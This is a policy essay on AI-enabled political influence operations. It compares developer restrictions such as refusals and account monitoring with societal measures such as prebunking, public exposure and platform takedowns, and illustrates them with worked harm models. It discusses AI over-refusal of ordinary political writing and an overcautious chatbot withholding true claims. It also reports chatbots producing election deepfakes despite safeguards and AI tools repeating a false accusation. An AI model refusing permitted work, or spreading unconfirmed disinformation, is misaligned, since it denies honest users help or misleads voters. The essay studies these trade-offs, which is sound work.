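A platform can delete a front organization's Facebook page but not its website, its email address or the articles it has placed in newspapers. Public exposure can warn people about these. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Slovakia, had drawn attention to the fake Moldovan polling institute before Meta published its findings. An editor who has read either account can reject the institute's next survey. Meta also publishes the web domains and other technical traces that operations leave, so that other companies can look for them on their own services.

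Governments can also expose information manipulation to the public. Moldova's centre for strategic communication published a set of cases from January to May 2026 in its *Public Awareness Report on Information Manipulation* (stratcom.md, 2026). The centre left out its sources and analytical tools so it could warn journalists and civil groups without showing operators how it had found the cases.

Publicizing an operation that hardly anyone has seen can spread its false claims. Suppose 5,000 people read the River Policy Institute's opinion piece, and a national broadcaster then exposes it in a story that reaches 500,000. If the story repeats the false claim and only 1% of the audience remembers the claim but not the warning, the story has misled 5,000 people, as many as read the original.

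Even hostile attention can help an operator. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites evidence that users who receive a Community Note, particularly those with small followings, often gain followers. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, studied leaked files from the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), he argued that anxious Western coverage helped the campaign more than its own posts did, because the company could show that coverage to its backers as proof of success.

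How much investigators publish about an influence operation should depend on how far it has spread. If only a few editors have received its articles, investigators can warn them privately and pass the technical details to platforms. Once a national newspaper has printed the story, staying silent no longer protects anyone, and a public account should begin with the false identity behind the story rather than the story's claim. Reporting how many people the operation reached also helps, because a statement such as "a Russian firm paid for posts that 57 people saw" is much harder to use in a sales pitch than one that omits the audience size.

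### American and European capacity

In October 2024 a fake video appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump. American security agencies publicly attributed it to Russia about a day later. Within a year, the US government had dismantled or cut back much of its capacity to make such attributions.

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda abroad, closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that succeeded it in April 2025.
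- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. The task force had investigated covert operations and passed leads to platforms.
- The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave the same month.
- Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on the subject, would shrink and hand its main functions to other offices.

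Officials defended several of these decisions as protecting free speech, arguing that the offices had encouraged platforms to suppress Americans' lawful opinions. That concern applies most directly to requests to remove posts. It is a weaker argument against telling the public that a foreign government made a video, because doing so does not remove any content.

AI companies, platforms and independent researchers can do part of this work, as the reports by OpenAI and Meta show, but they can't intercept a foreign agency's communications or compel a bank to hand over records. They also choose when to publish. Meta's August 2026 report mainly covers the first half of the year, so it can't show how operators used AI in the last months before the US midterm elections in November.

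The EU, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections under its Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election amid evidence of a coordinated campaign on the platform. In July 2025 the EU's voluntary code on disinformation became part of the act's framework, giving regulators a benchmark for judging what platforms do.

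The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these findings concerned false content, but all three failings make covert operations harder to spot. X also published no figures on its enforcement during the period the NATO centre's test covered, which points to the same weakness.

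In November 2025 the Commission also presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan that includes a network of independent fact-checkers and a centre where member states can share warnings about foreign manipulation. The plan could restore some of the coordination that the United States has given up, at least for European elections. It depends on governments that differ in how much they want to share and on platforms mostly based outside Europe.

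## When restriction is worth its cost

Governments may fail to organise or fund societal adaptation, which is one reason to restrict AI models as well. But refusing requests for ordinary political writing rarely prevents enough harm to justify the burden on honest users, because propagandists can usually get the same text from another model. Restriction is easier to defend for tasks that few honest people need and that freely available models perform less well.

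### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Limits on what a model can do tend to block honest uses along with harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. For example, a language model that refuses to write anything about violence can't help a student analyse a war novel. Measures that act later, such as removing a harmful image from social media, usually affect fewer innocent people, so Anderljung and Hazell prefer such measures when they are enough.

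*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* argues that restriction is most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: misuse would do especially serious harm, other measures work poorly alone, and the restriction can be aimed narrowly. The paper applies this reasoning to tools that predict new toxins, to harmful images, and to automated spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim). It doesn't discuss influence operations as an example, and they meet some of the conditions better than others.

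Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed probably changed few minds, though a forged announcement during a crisis could do serious harm. Measures other than restriction vary in effectiveness. Prebunking has small effects and corrections often come late, but an editor can keep a fake expert out of a newspaper with one phone call. Developers can target restrictions more narrowly for some tasks than for others. A request to run accounts for forty invented farmers is plainly deceptive, but a request for one political post reveals little about who wants it.

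A broad restriction would hamper a lot of open political use of AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements in the American midterm campaign. They were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Some were misleading, such as one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. But a filter that blocked all AI-generated political advertisements would mostly affect campaigns that advertise under their own names.

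### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks restriction can only buy time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a government can monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a particular ability out of the wrong hands is harder, she says, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

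Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability, which society can use to prepare. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner supports both, but opposes trying to stop the spread of such abilities indefinitely, since enforcement would have to become more invasive as the technology got cheaper.

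Toner was writing mainly about bioweapons and hacking. The buffer has run out for propaganda text, because anyone can now download a model that writes it well. The general lag between closed and open-weight models suggests a buffer of four to ten months for long persuasive conversations and automated account management. That is long enough to make and advertise a prebunking video or tighten the checks on new accounts, but far too short to teach media literacy to an electorate.

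Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent serious damage. Some people reply that defenders can always use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, and Toner thinks this works in some cases. It works only partly against influence operations, because a platform could use a better model to find coordinated accounts but not to make voters read corrections.

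Toner and the defenders of restriction disagree less than it seems. Toner wants companies to keep their newest models private for a while, and Anderljung, who defends restriction, is also the senior author of Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anderljung and Hazell expect restriction to become more necessary as models improve, while Toner expects it to become less practical.

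### The case for putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. Whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a phisher, and each step of a phishing attack can look innocent on its own. A model strict enough to stop the attacker would therefore also obstruct the marketer. They accept that refusals make misuse somewhat harder for casual offenders.

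Their argument applies well to influence operations, where the important deception is about who is speaking. They add that restriction can deprive defenders of useful tools. AI can help moderators identify coordinated campaigns, but a model trained to avoid propaganda may refuse to work with examples of it.

The argument is weaker against monitoring, which tracks an account's requests over weeks. Anderljung and Hazell use monitoring as their example of a targeted restriction, because a company can limit the accounts that keep producing harmful material without restricting most users.

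In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. Thompson argues that even AI's developers don't know some of its risks, which can justify extraordinary government controls. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limits on the spread of AI would gain a few months at most unless governments also controlled open-weight models and ordinary access to capable ones. A defence that relied on such limits could also collapse if a single breakthrough made training cheap. Thompson's argument is least convincing for influence operations, because they are an old and fairly well understood danger, though automated conversation could still bring surprises.

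A more serious problem for the resilience-first position is that much of the resilience doesn't exist yet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". They say people underinvest because the benefits are spread across society, so no single company or agency gains enough to fund the work. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund has $2 million, and the UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, whereas private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it will support.

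Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Recent reports support this. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who describe weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry before the midterms. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) relay researchers' findings that election officials need more money, expertise and coordination to deal with AI.

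Researchers have tried prebunking and media literacy on tens of thousands of people, but whether these measures reduce the harm from AI propaganda is largely untested. One study that did use AI text, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. Warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally. It did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article, but refuting the article afterwards did. Restriction has no better record, because nobody has measured how much refusals and bans reduce propaganda.

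### Were the fears exaggerated?

If AI propaganda does little harm, neither societal adaptation nor capability restriction deserves much money, and a strict refusal policy is especially hard to justify. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) addressed three common fears about generative AI and misinformation and argued that they were overblown.

- *Quantity.* People's appetite for misinformation limits how much they consume, and there was already more than enough to satisfy it.
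- *Quality.* Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved fakes. AI also helps honest journalists, so it would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.
- *Personalisation.* Targeted political messages have small effects, and AI doesn't make it cheaper to get a message in front of the right person.

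The 2024 elections mostly supported earlier doubts about AI's influence. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says the earlier alarm rested on very little evidence. *Don't Panic Yet*, a follow-up to a 2023 article, argues that this is mainly because mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Another study showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

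Later experiments support the point about personalisation, and the point about reach has held up for most covert operations. Bengio and colleagues note that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

The argument about quality has held up less well. Bogus Bylines used fluent AI text to get past editors. The fake videos of the war between Israel and Iran reached an enormous audience, though this arguably fits the 2023 argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier, who allowed that extra supply could matter where demand was unmet. They also warned that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with strong media, while No Bell and Dark Clark did much of their work in Africa and Latin America.

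The biggest gap in Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is in a footnote, where they set aside as entirely speculative the idea that chatbots might befriend people on social media and then mislead them. Experiments have since found that conversations persuade people considerably more than written messages do. Their overall conclusion may still be right, because nobody has shown that a covert campaign can hold such conversations with large numbers of willing voters, but it can no longer depend on AI being bad at persuasion.

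### A simple model of harm

Chen and colleagues separate receiving a message from accepting it. Adding the production of the message gives a rough formula for the harm an operation does:

harm = attempts × usable share × people reached × effect per person

An attempt is one piece of content the operator tries to produce, and the usable share is the proportion of attempts that succeed. "People reached" is the average audience per usable piece, and the effect is the share of that audience whose opinion changes and stays changed until the vote. The table shows which factor each measure mainly affects.

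| Factor | Capability restriction | Societal adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Bans, identity checks and regional blocks, which waste operators' time | Fines and criminal penalties |
| Usable share | Refusals, withheld weights | Little direct effect |
| People reached | Limits on automated account management | Platform removals, editors' checks, notes on posts, public exposure |
| Effect per person | Limits on covert persuasive conversation | Prebunking, media literacy teaching, corrections |

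Suppose the river-treaty firm wants 1,000 posts and its chatbot writes all of them. Each post reaches 40 real people and persuades one in 200 of them. The campaign then changes 1,000 × 1 × 40 × 0.005 = 200 minds. These inputs are invented, and the field experiments suggest the effect could be smaller.

The chatbot's developer adopts a strict policy, and the model writes only 10% of the posts. If the firm running the campaign gave up on the rest, it would change 20 minds instead of 200. But the firm takes the refused requests to an open-weight model, which writes 90% of them. Together the two models write 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91 of the posts, and the campaign changes 182 minds. Switching models undoes nine-tenths of the policy's apparent benefit. If the switch also delays the firm enough to cut its attempts by a tenth, the total falls to about 164, so the delay prevents about as much harm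 as the refusals.

Prebunking does even less against this campaign. In the middle scenario for a prebunking video, about 1.05% of voters can recognise the firm's technique on voting day because of the video. Even if that protects them completely, the video would protect only two of the 200 voters whose minds the campaign would otherwise change. Showing it to every voter, instead of 30% of them, would protect seven.

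### When the ranking changes

Different assumptions can reverse the order. The table uses the example above, changing only the stated assumption and leaving out the lost time.

| Assumption | Minds changed with neither measure | Prevented by strict refusals | Prevented by prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm takes every refused request to the open-weight model | 200 | 18 | 2 |
| The firm gives up on half of the refused requests | 200 | 99 | 2 |
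| The open-weight model never refuses | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Prebunking works as well as in the Instagram study, and 60% of voters watch | 200 | 18 | 26 |
| Human writers use the same technique on another five million people | 25,200 | 18 | 265 |

Refusals work best against an operator who gives up easily, and prebunking works best when many campaigns share a technique. Against the firm, removing accounts is a better defence than either. A platform that removed the forty accounts early enough to prevent half of the views would keep 100 people from being persuaded, whichever model had written the posts.

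The formula uses averages, but some accounts get far more attention than others, as in the Fish Food operation. An operator with one large account needs only one good text, so refusing nine requests in ten may hardly reduce the harm. The formula also leaves out distraction, lost trust, and any effect on honest users.

The tradeoff for ordinary posts can be estimated roughly. In the earlier comparison, the stricter model blocked three or four more propaganda posts per 1,000 requests than the more lenient one, but it also obstructed almost 250 more honest requests. If each post changes 0.2 minds on average, the blocked posts would have changed about 0.7 minds. If people then use an open-weight model to write nine-tenths of those posts anyway, the extra strictness prevents only about 0.07 changed minds, or one for every 3,500 or so honest requests obstructed. This estimate could easily be wrong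 by a factor of ten, but even then, ordinary posts would be a poor place to be strict.

### Speed, burdens and abuse by governments

The fastest measures tend to be those a single company controls, such as updating a model to change what it refuses to do. The slowest are often those that protect people against every kind of propaganda, such as school courses, which take years to reach a whole electorate.

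| Measure | How soon it can help | Who mainly pays | Who else bears a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | When the company updates its model | The AI company | Honest users with suspicious-looking requests |
| Monitoring and bans | Once investigators notice a pattern | The AI company | Users whose conversations staff may read |
| Platform removals | Once the platform finds the accounts | The platform | Real people mistaken for fake accounts |
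| Prebunking advertisements | Within weeks | An election authority, platform or donor | Honest publishers whom viewers learn to distrust |
| School courses | Over years | Taxpayers | Teachers and pupils, who lose time for other subjects |

Kapoor and Narayanan object that restriction burdens toolmakers and their customers instead of the people who do the harm. This is true, but it doesn't rule out restriction. Banks check customers who have done nothing wrong, and most people accept that because the checks are limited and money laundering does real damage. Similar burdens seem harder to justify when the harm is a post that 40 people read.

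Governments could abuse either approach. A state that licenses models can decide what citizens may write with them, and some Chinese models already avoid well-documented criticism of Beijing. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that such powers tend to grow. They cite a 1995 US bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, and past US restrictions on exporting encryption software that now protects online banking.

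A ruling party could also abuse adaptation, by using a law against election interference to prosecute critics or by running prebunking videos that present the opposition's arguments as manipulation. But adaptation spreads the work among schools, newspapers, platforms and courts, so a government would have to control many of them. With restriction, it may need to pressure only a few companies. Under either approach, rules against hidden identities are harder to abuse than rules against false content.

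### Where restriction is strongest

Restriction is easier to justify when it targets the impersonation of real people. A request for a fake recording of a named consul reveals much more about the requester's intent than a request for an essay about trade. Satirists and film-makers have honest uses for imitation, but they are fewer than the people who write about politics, so restriction would hinder fewer honest users. A single fake can also reach a large audience. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, up to 20,000 voters received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting.

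Companies don't yet enforce such limits reliably. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies, but their safeguards had significant flaws. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. An operator can also try another image or voice generator, so the restriction mainly adds cost and delay.

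*Managing accounts automatically.* A model that runs accounts for forty fake farmers needs context showing that they are fake, or at least the details of forty invented lives. That is far more context than a single post provides, which answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The operator also has to keep using the model throughout the campaign, so the developer has many chances to detect it. Few honest users need a large set of false identities. Operators can again switch to an open-weight model, however. One ran the whole campaign in the IO Factory simulation, so a developer shouldn't count on this restriction to delay them for long.

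When operators use fake accounts to persuade people through conversation at scale, the quality of the model may matter enough for restriction to work even if every operator switches to a freely available substitute. Suppose the accounts hold 20,000 conversations and permanently change the minds of 5% of the people involved, or 1,000 people. If the substitute is a third less persuasive, forcing operators to use it prevents about 330 of those changes.

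The gap may be smaller than a third. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenfold increase in training computation increases persuasion by only about 1.8 percentage points. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters were among the best at persuading a simulated voter, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used commercial model. The voter was another AI, so the result may not carry over to people, but it gives reason to doubt that operators need a leading company's model.

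Restricting covert chatbot conversations should do little harm to honest campaigners. In an experiment on immigration policy, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or as an AI. A campaign that has to disclose its chatbot therefore probably loses little influence. For the same reason, disclosure alone won't protect voters from persuasion, so a company that wants to limit covert operations also has to look for accounts that hold political conversations under false names.

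A developer's safeguards are hardest to evade when a voter, rather than a propagandist, is asking the chatbot questions. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Such answers can increase an operation's reach and effect because many people trust these tools.

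If those tools had declined to repeat the accusation without reliable confirmation, the operator could not have bypassed the safeguard by switching models. However, an overcautious chatbot might also withhold true accusations against politicians. It could reduce this risk by telling the user who had made the claim and that no reliable outlet had confirmed it.
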